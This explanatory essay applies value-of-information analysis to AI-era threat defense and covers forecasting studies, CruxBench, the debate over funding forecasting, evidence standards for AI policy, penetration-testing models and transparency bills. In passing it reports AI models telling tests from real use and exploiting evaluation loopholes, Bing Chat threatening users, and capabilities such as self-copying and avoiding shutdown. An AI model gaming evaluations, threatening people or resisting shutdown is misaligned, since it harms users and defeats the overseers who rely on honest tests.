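Even a short lapse in funding can cause a long loss of protection if trained staff leave and sites drop out. Suppose a program costs $100 million a year and provides expected protection worth $300 million a year. If closing it for one year meant that it took another two years to rebuild, the country would lose $900 million in expected protection to save $100 million. Systems with everyday uses are easier to keep going, because a health department that tracks measles and influenza every week sees results long before any attack. Funders who want protection against rare threats should add untargeted sequencing to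 routine programs where they can, and commit funding for several years at a time.

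## Which uncertainties are worth paying to resolve?

A planner can rank uncertainties by their expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI), which is the value of learning one uncertain quantity exactly while the others stay uncertain. A quantity's EVPPI is above zero only if some of its plausible values would change the planner's choice. The best-known efforts to find informative questions about AI risk have instead ranked them by how much the answers would change people's beliefs.

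### How EVPPI ranks unknowns

So far, the official in the three-threat example has known how well each defense works. Suppose instead that broad hardening is equally likely to leave a loss of 30 or 70, and that a tailored defense is equally likely to leave a loss of 0 or 40 when its threat arrives. The average losses are still 50 and 20, so the official should still harden.

| What the official learns | What the official then does | Expected loss | EVPPI |
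|---|---|---|---|
| Which threat is coming | Tailors to it | 20 | 30 |
| How well hardening works | Hardens if it leaves 30, tailors to A if it leaves 70 | 45 | 5 |
| How well tailored defenses work | Hardens either way | 50 | 0 |

In symbols:

EVPPI = minₐ E(a) − Σ_q p(q) minₐ E(a | q)

Here q is a possible value of the quantity, p(q) is its probability, E(a) is the expected loss from action a, and E(a | q) is the expected loss from a once the planner knows q.

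The official is as unsure about tailored defenses as about hardening, since each could turn out 20 better or worse than average. But even a perfect defense against A would leave an expected loss of 50, the same as hardening, because there is a 50 percent chance that another threat comes. A study of tailored defenses is therefore worth nothing here. So the unknown that contributes most to the uncertainty about total harm isn't always the best one to study. In the cyber risk models of Murray and colleagues, four factors contributed about equally to that uncertainty, but a planner can't tell from this which one to investigate first.

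The values also can't be added together. Once the official knows which threat is coming, the tailored defense is better even if hardening leaves only 30, so the study of hardening is no longer worth anything.

Planners can rank narrower questions the same way. Learning for certain whether the threat is A would be worth 15, whether it is B would be worth 14, and whether it is C would be worth 6. Although B is less likely than A, the question about B is worth nearly as much, because ruling out B raises the probability of A to 0.71 and justifies a defense against A.

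### From a list of unknowns to a purchase

Planners can often find the questions worth paying for without a full calculation, in four steps.

1. List the choices that are really available, with their costs.
2. For each unknown, find the value at which the best choice changes.
3. Estimate the chance that the true value is on the other side of that point.
4. Find the cheapest test that could reveal this, and compare its price with the expected saving.

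Suppose again that DNA order screening costs $100 million a year and that a $1 trillion outbreak has a yearly probability of about 0.3 percent. Screening then pays for itself if it removes at least 3.3 percent of the risk. If a planner thinks it equally likely to remove 2 percent or 10 percent, it prevents $180 million in damage a year on average, so the planner should buy it. But if the true figure is 2 percent, screening prevents only $60 million, and a planner who knew this would save $40 million a year by not buying it. Since there is a 50 percent chance of that, learning how well screening works is worth $20 million a year.

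If screening removes 6 percent of the risk on average, the choice changes only when the yearly outbreak risk is below about 0.17 percent. A planner who puts that risk between 0.2 and 0.7 percent would make the same choice anywhere in that range, and so should pay someone to place harmless test orders that ought to trigger screening rather than pay for a better estimate of the risk.

The table applies the same steps to other choices. The range for follow-through (the chance that people complete a response in time) is an assumption.

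| Unknown | Choice it affects | Where the choice changes | Plausible range | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of an untested team | Forecasts or extra hardening | 60% | 40–60% | Score the team's past forecasts |
| Follow-through on 70% forecasts | Forecasts or extra hardening | 51% | 40–90% | Trace what happened to recent warnings |
| Share of outbreak risk that screening removes | Screening or nothing | 3.3% | 2–10% | Place test orders |
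| Yearly outbreak risk | Screening or nothing | 0.17% | 0.2–0.7% | None needed |

Timing matters too, so a rough answer in a month can be worth more than a precise one in two years.

### Finding informative questions

To use this procedure, planners must already know which unknowns to consider. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find them. A conditional tree is a branching diagram that starts with an estimate of a distant outcome, in this case human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Each branch point is an earlier event that would raise or lower the estimate.

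The researchers, from the Forecasting Research Institute, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to name events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would substantially change their estimate. A writing team then turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to score.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these and other ratings to choose a short list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on the list, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. This let the researchers compare 13 questions from the interviews with 10 popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Each question's score is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction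 that the answer would remove on average, so a question that settled whether extinction would happen would score 100 percent.

| Question | Origin | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, does AI kill over a million people without anyone intending it, followed by an ineffective global response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, do AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs? | Interviews | 3.55% |
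| By 2030, do experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap to make? | Interviews | 1.37% |
| By 2030, does an AI pass the Turing test in a well-known bet? | Popular | 0.27% |
| By 2040, does machine intelligence match human intelligence? | Popular | 0.14% |

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average about nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

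The comparison favors the interviews because people on forecasting sites mostly choose questions that interest them, not ones that predict something else. A few strong opinions produced the highest scores. One forecaster thought there was only a 0.5 percent chance that AI would cut many people off from money, voting and so on, but would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1 percent to 10 percent if that happened. Without that person, the question's average would fall from 3.55 percent to roughly 0.5 percent. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions, so the ranking is weak evidence about which question to study first.

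The scores also depend on people's predictions of how they would react to news, and the 2025 biosecurity survey gave reason to doubt those predictions. Many of the superforecasters initially gave contradictory answers, such as rating the event and extinction both happening as more likely than extinction overall.

The results also depend on who answers. The eight superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25 percent on average, while 11 experts who rated some of the same questions put it at 17 percent. The question about pathogens, probably the most useful of the five to a defense planner, scored 1.37 percent with the superforecasters and 0.18 percent with the experts.

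### What a disagreement can and can't settle

The Forecasting Research Institute had brought similar groups together in April and May 2023 for an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. Eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts worried about AI spent eight weeks looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31. The institute reported that the skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried experts' fell from 25 to 20 percent.

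One of the best near-term questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. The worried experts would be somewhat reassured if years of further progress passed without one. But the participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, which get a lot of public attention, were less informative.

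Such stubbornness isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) found that about a third of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted.

A planner may not need the two groups to agree on the chance of catastrophe. If a defense is worth buying when that chance is above 0.1 percent, both groups should support it. If the threshold is 1 percent, only the worried experts should support it. Resolving a question that would move their estimate from 20 to 19 percent wouldn't change their choice. It could change the skeptics' choice only if one of the possible answers would raise the skeptics' estimate about eightfold.

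The direction in which a forecast moves can also mislead. The worried experts in the conditional trees study thought extinction more likely if AI cut many people off from money or voting. In the adversarial collaboration, a similar group thought catastrophe less likely after a series of deadly incidents. The Forecasting Research Institute explained in reply to a reader that this was mainly because the group expected governments and companies to then take the danger seriously. The lower estimate therefore depends partly on how officials respond, and officials who took it as a reason to do less would weaken the basis for it.

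### Moving beliefs and improving defenses

In both studies, "value of information" means how far an answer would move someone's belief about catastrophe. In decision analysis, it means how much the answer would improve a choice, which is what EVPPI measures. The two measures would match for someone whose only task was to state a probability and who was paid according to its accuracy on a logarithmic scale. A defense planner has to choose among a few expensive options, so a question can score high on one measure and zero on the other.

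The $10 million laboratory described earlier pays for itself if the chance of a pathogen attack during its lifetime is above 0.5 percent. Suppose an official thinks the chance is 10 percent, and a study is equally likely to raise this to 18 percent or lower it to 2 percent. Both figures are above 0.5 percent, so the official should build the laboratory either way, and the study is worth nothing for this decision. This is true even though the study would remove, on average, about 12 percent of the official's uncertainty about an attack, nearly twice the score of the superforecasters' best question.

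A question that scores zero can still be valuable to the official. The data notes for the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* describe an imaginary forecaster, Eve, who sees a 15 percent chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. Eve's estimate of an AI catastrophe is 3 percent whether or not this happens, so the question scores zero. Suppose the attack would hit hospitals in the official's state, and a $20 million backup system would prevent $100 million in damage. At 15 percent, the system prevents only $15 million in damage on average, so the official shouldn't buy it. If the official knew the attack was coming, buying the system would save $80 million after its cost. Knowing the answer in advance is therefore worth 15 percent of $80 million, or $12 million, to the official.

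Scores based on belief are still a reasonable way to find promising questions when nobody yet knows who will use the answers, because an answer that changes none of a planner's relevant beliefs can't change the plan. Before paying to answer a high-scoring question, though, the planner should replace "extinction by 2100" with the quantity the budget depends on.

Coefficient Giving, a large funder, asked for "action-guiding" forecasts in its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools. It noted that a candidate's chance of winning an election might rise from 45 to 60 percent without clear policy implications for most people. It suggested that forecasts of what will happen *if* someone adopts a policy are often more relevant. For example, an estimate of how much screening would reduce the risk of an outbreak can be used directly in calculating whether screening is worthwhile.

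### Can AI models find the questions?

McCaslin and colleagues considered their method too laborious for most topics. If eight people spent 20 minutes on each of 75 questions, the ratings alone would take 200 hours. AI models could do this work far more cheaply if they were good at it.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Each model read up to ten news articles about a question and proposed another question that should have an answer within a particular 30-day period. The researchers then measured how far the betting odds on the original question moved when that answer came.

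The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits of information. Moments chosen at random scored 0.007, and the largest move in each period, chosen with hindsight, averaged 0.129. Only three of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, did significantly better than random timing. The hindsight figure isn't a realistic target, because some of the largest moves came from events no one could have anticipated.

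Small differences in a question's wording had large effects on its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one prediction market was on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude generated a question about whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the market's odds moved substantially when they did. DeepSeek's model generated one about whether police would arrest *and charge* a suspect. That question scored almost nothing because the charges came four days later, when the odds already reflected the arrests. A planner who sets a trigger for action could make the same mistake by waiting for a formal announcement that adds little to what is already known.

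Stronger models generally asked better questions (the correlation with a general index of capability was 0.90). The design excluded the newest models, so current ones may do better. Other news can change the odds at the same time, which makes the scores noisy. Like the institute's studies, the benchmark measures changes in belief. Dai and colleagues found that other models forecast more accurately after learning the answers to Claude's questions, but they didn't test whether anyone made a better decision.

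Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, which would change their cost more than their value. In the three-threat example, the 50 percent forecasts are worth 1.25, so at a price of 0.05 instead of 5 they would return 25 for each unit spent. That is far more than extra hardening would return, but the 45 percent forecasts would still be worth nothing.

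Cheaper forecasts also don't give officials more time to read them or act on them. If an official's staff needs a day to check a forecast and decide how to respond, staff time soon becomes the main expense. Cheap forecasting therefore makes it more important to choose questions based on which decisions the answers could change.

### Does forecasting deserve its funding?

In 2026, forecasters argued publicly over whether their field had produced enough to justify its funding. Abramovitch, a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, estimated in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that donors in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most cost-effective ways of doing good, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Abramovitch could point to lives saved by malaria charities and hens freed from cages, but knew of hardly any forecast that had led to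 a demonstrably better decision. Abramovitch thought funders had started with a tool they enjoyed and then looked for problems to solve with it.

Rosenberg replied that much of the influence is private. He said the Forecasting Research Institute had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and advised senior US national security officials, but could share few details. He also gave a public example from the institute's 2022 tournament, whose prediction that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks helped inspire Coefficient Giving to fund better ones. He conceded that the accuracy of AI capability forecasts had been disappointing and that the field's impact was far from what he had hoped for.

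A single forecast can be worth its price under the expected value of sample information (EVSI) even if it confirms the existing plan, but a large collection of forecasts should have changed some plans. If moving a dollar to a better use gains 20 cents, $100 million of forecasting would have to redirect $500 million to break even. Redirecting that much money should leave some public trace, unless most of the changes took place inside companies or secret programs. Abramovitch therefore has a good case that past spending earned a poor return, though the spending total is only an estimate. The Swift Centre, one of the organizations on the list, objected that it had not received millions and earned most of its income from clients.

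That argument is weaker against the next grant, because much of the earlier money went to platforms and research methods. A funder can now pay for forecasts on a specific decision without paying for those again.

Rosenberg's private examples can't settle the matter either. Even if a forecast "informed" a policy, the policy might have been the same without it, or the change might not have been an improvement. The benchmark example is stronger evidence because a funder did something new, but nobody has shown how valuable the new benchmarks were. Outsiders should give the confidential cases some weight, because organizations that keep asking for forecasts presumably find them useful, but less weight than a documented change of plan.

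In the discussion of Abramovitch's post, a grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge argued that no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65 percent than on one of 63. The EVSI supports this, since in the three-threat example an official who mistakenly hardens when the probability of a threat is 65 percent adds only 2 to the expected loss. Funders should therefore pay for accuracy where large errors are still common, as in forecasts of attacks, and not for small refinements to forecasts that are already good.

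An organizer of the 2025 and 2026 AI forecasting surveys wrote, in the LessWrong discussion of the same post, that the surveys were meant to show how fast AI was moving compared with expectations and who was forecasting it well, not to produce predictions for important decisions. The organizer spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 survey and others spent perhaps 20 to 60 more, which is little time for evidence about forecasters' accuracy.

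Coefficient Giving closed its dedicated forecasting fund on March 30, 2026, but still makes forecasting grants through other programs, including one on advanced AI. In that program, AI forecasting projects now compete for funding with other ways of reducing the same risks.

One researcher in the discussion is planning a randomized trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which may provide better evidence. Funders can also collect their own evidence if officials write down in advance which findings would lead them to move money. Funders can then check whether the officials moved it as they said they would. When a decision is secret, an auditor with clearance could read the records and publish only how many plans changed and how much money moved.

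## Should planners learn first, harden first or do both at once?

Once planners know which questions are worth answering, they must decide whether to wait for the answers before building defenses. Waiting makes sense only if they will get the answer early enough to finish the right defense before the threat arrives. They often can't count on that with AI-enabled threats, so they should usually start general hardening right away and keep learning while it protects them.

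### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which experts wrote for governments that had met at Bletchley Park in 2023, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI can advance suddenly, so policymakers often have to decide before they have much evidence. Early measures may be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that don't work. An agency that builds a program around the wrong defense soon has staff and contractors who depend on it, so the program may continue even after the uncertainty that led to the mistake is resolved. But waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence. According to the report, reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit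 loopholes in evaluations.

### How much evidence should policy require?

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit to far-reaching measures. They also called for more research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that posed by older tools such as search engines. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave similar reasons that year for vetoing SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The concern is reasonable because a rule against a danger that AI doesn't increase could be expensive without protecting anyone.

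Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence can keep the evidence from ever appearing. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study the harms that are easiest to measure. Finally, a system can have a good record until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

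A good record is especially weak evidence about rare threats. If the yearly risk of an AI-enabled pandemic were 0.3 percent, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be 97 percent. If the risk were ten times as high, the chance would still be 74 percent.

Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by demanding more proof. They criticize the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties. The group disclosed several of those ties in later work. Such ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

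Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully met nine in February 2025, and the US had met one.

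Since this exchange, Bommasani and colleagues have recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require large AI companies to disclose more about safety, track harms after release and protect independent researchers from legal action. They also warn that industries have used calls for evidence to justify inaction. Both groups would therefore have governments start collecting information now. They disagree mainly about how much evidence governments need before restricting what developers can do. State emergency officials and water utilities rarely have to decide whether to impose such restrictions.

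### How long can a planner afford to wait?

In the three-threat example, the 70 percent forecasts were worth 7.8 if the official could act on them immediately. Suppose instead that the official needs time to get the forecast and build a defense against the threat it predicts, and that the threat is equally likely to arrive at any time during the year. Hardening without a forecast works from the first day and leaves an expected loss of 50.

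| Time until the chosen defense is ready | Expected loss if the official waits unprotected | Expected loss if the official hardens while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| 1 month | 47.0 | 42.9 |
| 3 months | 56.7 | 44.2 |
| 6 months | 71.1 | 46.1 |

An official who waits for information before hardening does worse than one who hardens without waiting if the wait is longer than about seven weeks. Even if the information is perfect, the limit is four and a half months. Hardening while waiting is better at every delay, but it requires money that the official can redirect later. Money for staff time and rented services can usually be redirected, but money for a new building can't.

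A study may also fail to identify the threat. Suppose that if a study succeeds, the official will know the threat with certainty and can have the matching defense ready in three months, but if it fails, the official can only start hardening then. Waiting unprotected would be worthwhile only if the study had more than about a 56 percent chance of success.

Learning first can still be the right choice when the wait is short and the purchase is large. Suppose a utility is about to spend $5 million on protective equipment, and a test due in two weeks has a 30 percent chance of showing that the equipment won't work on its system. Waiting for the test saves $1.5 million on average. If an attack that does $20 million in damage has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, going two weeks without the equipment adds at most about $77,000 to the expected loss.

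### When the uncertainty outlasts the decision

Some questions won't have answers in two weeks or even in several years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's 2026 review, covers forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It finds that even colleagues who share a background and see the same evidence often disagree sharply about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Their disagreement may last until AI's development settles it, possibly after governments have had to make important decisions. If the shortest credible forecasts are right, many of the preparations the review discusses wouldn't be finished in time.

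They therefore advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of preparing for one predicted date. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A state official could similarly write a response plan for a week in which the water controllers in several towns fail at once, then check whether the state has enough engineers and bottled water.

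Scenarios show what to prepare for but not how much to spend. RAND's researchers acknowledge that planners can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. They also describe drawbacks of preparing too much that are easy to overlook, such as rules that favor large companies over small ones or keep defenders from using AI. A planner can limit overpreparing by calculating a break-even probability for each scenario, which is how likely the scenario must be for the preparation to be worthwhile.

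The review also advises matching the timing of a response to the kind of harm. Security agencies should respond when someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, because waiting until it is widely available may leave them too little time. Governments can wait to see how AI affects jobs before they expand help for workers, but before then they need to build the systems that would deliver it.

Its advice on triggers is less consistent. It recommends concrete ones, such as reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects that take several weeks without human help. But it also warns against automatic "trip wires", because AI has already passed many milestones without a dramatic change in policy. Planners can reconcile the two by using triggers to start a review of expensive measures, with a named person responsible for the decision. For an easy response such as installing a patch, an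 automatic rule avoids unnecessary debate.

### Letting attacks reveal the weak points

If nobody can predict where attackers will strike, a defender might wait and see. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) examines this strategy. In its model, a defender protects an asset against 25 possible attacks, each with its own defense. In every round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack that the defender hasn't blocked, as long as it is profitable. The attacker knows what each attack costs, but the defender has only estimates and may be wrong about which is cheapest.

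In their numerical example, the asset is worth $1 million and each successful attack takes $25,000. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000 and so on. If these estimates are exactly right, the defender should block the 11 attacks that cost $25,000 or less, after which no attack is profitable. The table shows what happens when the estimates are less certain.

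| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defenses bought, with only one chance to buy | Rounds with an attack | Defenses bought at the start, if the defender can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can add defenses later buys fewer at the start and suffers more attacks than one who must buy them all at once. But the return on security spending rises from 31 to 53 percent, because the defender buys fewer defenses that turn out to be unnecessary. With high uncertainty, a defender with only one chance to buy defenses buys none, since the attacker would probably find a gap anyway. If the defender can add defenses later, some protection is still worth buying.

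British banks hardened first and learned from how criminals responded. After the banks began requiring PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases that didn't need the physical card. This shift was faster than the banks had expected. Many then introduced devices to check PINs for online payments.

This strategy works only if the defender can absorb the losses from the attacks it learns from. In the example, an attack costs 2.5 percent of the asset's value. With moderate uncertainty, the wait-and-see defender suffers 3.7 more attacks per 100 rounds, or about $92,500 in extra damage. The model leaves out harm to others, and Böhme and Moore note that governments may need to correct for it. If each attack also did $10 million in damage to the public, the extra attacks would add $37 million. For a threat such as an engineered pandemic,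 even one attack could do more damage than all the defenses together would cost.

The defender also needs time to respond between attacks. A defender who needs a week to fix each weakness would learn too late from an intruder like the one Unit 42 described, who used AI to exploit dozens of weaknesses within hours.

### Paying testers to find the weak points first

Defenders can also pay to learn about weaknesses before an attack. *Optimal Information Security Investment with Penetration Testing* (Böhme and Félegyházi, 2010) simplifies the weakest-link model and adds penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission and report what they find. At the start of each round, the defender can pay for a test that may reveal the cheapest unblocked attack. If it does, the defender blocks that attack immediately. The attacker then uses the next cheapest attack if it is profitable,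 and the defender can block that one too.

Suppose 10 profitable attacks remain, each would do $25,000 in damage, and blocking one costs $1,000 per round. Without testing, the defender suffers one attack per round and finds all the gaps only after 10 attacks. If a test always succeeds, the defender finds two gaps per round, one from the test and one from the attack, and suffers only five attacks. Five tests therefore prevent $125,000 in damage but add $30,000 to the cost of protection, because the defender starts paying for it sooner. They are worth buying if they cost less than $19,000 each on average. Tests that succeed half the time would be worth about half as much.

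Böhme and Félegyházi prove that a defender who finds testing worthwhile should continue until no profitable attack remains. In their example, the first test adds $10,000 to the cost of protection but the fifth adds only $2,000, so later tests are worth more than earlier ones. Real organizations often stop after the first round because finding some problems gives them a false sense of security. Böhme and Félegyházi also find that testing almost always increases the return on security spending.

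These results depend on the favorable assumptions that every successful test finds the weakness attackers would use next, that the defender fixes it at once, that the fix always works, and that no new weaknesses appear. In Project Glasswing, repairs lagged far behind discoveries. Software also changes constantly, so testers may never run out of weaknesses to find. A sensible owner would keep testing only as long as the engineers can keep up with the repairs.

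Testing is a much better way to learn about catastrophic threats than waiting for attacks, but in the example attackers still reveal half of the weaknesses. If a single attack could be disastrous, the owner should finish testing before connecting the system to the internet, or rely on broad hardening until the tests are done. Testing also reveals only the defender's own weaknesses. A rehearsal can show that a health department is slow to trace contacts, but not whether anyone is planning to release a pathogen.

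### How hardening and learning affect each other

General defenses give planners time to use slow information. In the three-threat example, forecasts that take six months to act on are worth nothing to an official who must wait unprotected, but worth 3.9 to one who hardens in the meantime.

Some work provides both protection and knowledge. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the weakest-link model to secure software engineering, in which developers look for and prevent security problems while building a program. In the extended model, this work reduces the defender's uncertainty about flaws and makes attacks more expensive. Similarly, a utility that lists all its computers to patch them also learns which ones outsiders can reach.

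Hardening and learning can also compete for the same skilled people. Suppose a utility's engineers have 90 working days for security this year, and each serious weakness takes 3 days to find and 6 to fix. If they spend 30 days searching and 60 days repairing, they can find and fix 10 weaknesses. If they divide their time equally, they will find 15 but fix only 7. Outside testers would free the engineers from searching, but the utility would still need someone to make the repairs.

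In new fields, more money may not quickly buy knowledge or protection. One example is technology that would let rival countries check how each other's AI chips are being used without revealing secrets. Fist, Khan and colleagues report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide are working on it. A funder who doubled the field's budget would first have to train people or hire them away from other security work.

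### Transparency as a purchase of information

AI companies already know some of what planners pay forecasters to estimate, including how their unreleased models perform and how much of their research AI now does. Disclosing this information can take very little effort. When Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed how much computing power the company's models had used, a single post showed that public estimates had typically been too high.

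The think tank IFP makes transparency a main part of its 2026 proposals on AI that automates AI research. Fist and colleagues, who wrote the proposals, chose measures that would impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks turned out to be small. They want companies to publish information on the science of AI progress, how well AI performs research tasks, how far each company has automated its research, how it manages the risks, and how it wants its models to behave.

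Two bills before the US Congress already include some of this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and periodically send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can substantially speed up AI research. Planners could learn about a dangerous capability before any public release, and so could use more of the adaptation buffer.

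Disclosure could help competitors or China, but Fist and colleagues argue that leading companies in the US and China probably already understand most of the general technical information, though they would keep some breakthroughs secret. Fist and colleagues also oppose legal mandates to publish information about the science of AI or companies' progress in automating research, and would reserve mandates for risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how models should behave.

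That would leave companies free to withhold some of the information planners most need. Casper and colleagues warn that voluntary disclosure tends to be selective, and that companies have a legal reason not to write about dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. They quote legal guidance for companies on the legal risk of an engineer's email describing a possible design flaw. A duty to document risks would reduce this problem, though lawyers might still make the documents as vague as the law allows. Until such a duty exists, planners shouldn't treat a company's silence as evidence of safety.

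Developers may also object to the paperwork. Casper and colleagues answer that process rules are usually much less burdensome than restrictions, and that leading companies have already promised to do much of the work. They also defend applying the rules only to models above a certain cost or amount of computing power, because a company covered by mistake just has to fill out some extra forms. But a threshold can miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train, and then planners get no warning.

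Another worry is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were necessary. That is a good answer if officials interpret the information correctly, but a badly explained incident could still lead to a poor rule, so agencies need people who can judge what the reports mean.

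Staff are the main expense. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing office, and an earlier IFP plan called for 184 staff. If an outbreak that would cause $1 trillion in damage has a 0.3 percent chance of happening each year, the expected damage is $3 billion a year. CAISI would pay for itself by helping defenders avert 2.8 percent of that, even if it helped with no other threat. But the FRONTIER Act's confidential reports would go to the Department of Commerce, so a water utility would benefit only if officials there turned them into a warning it could use.
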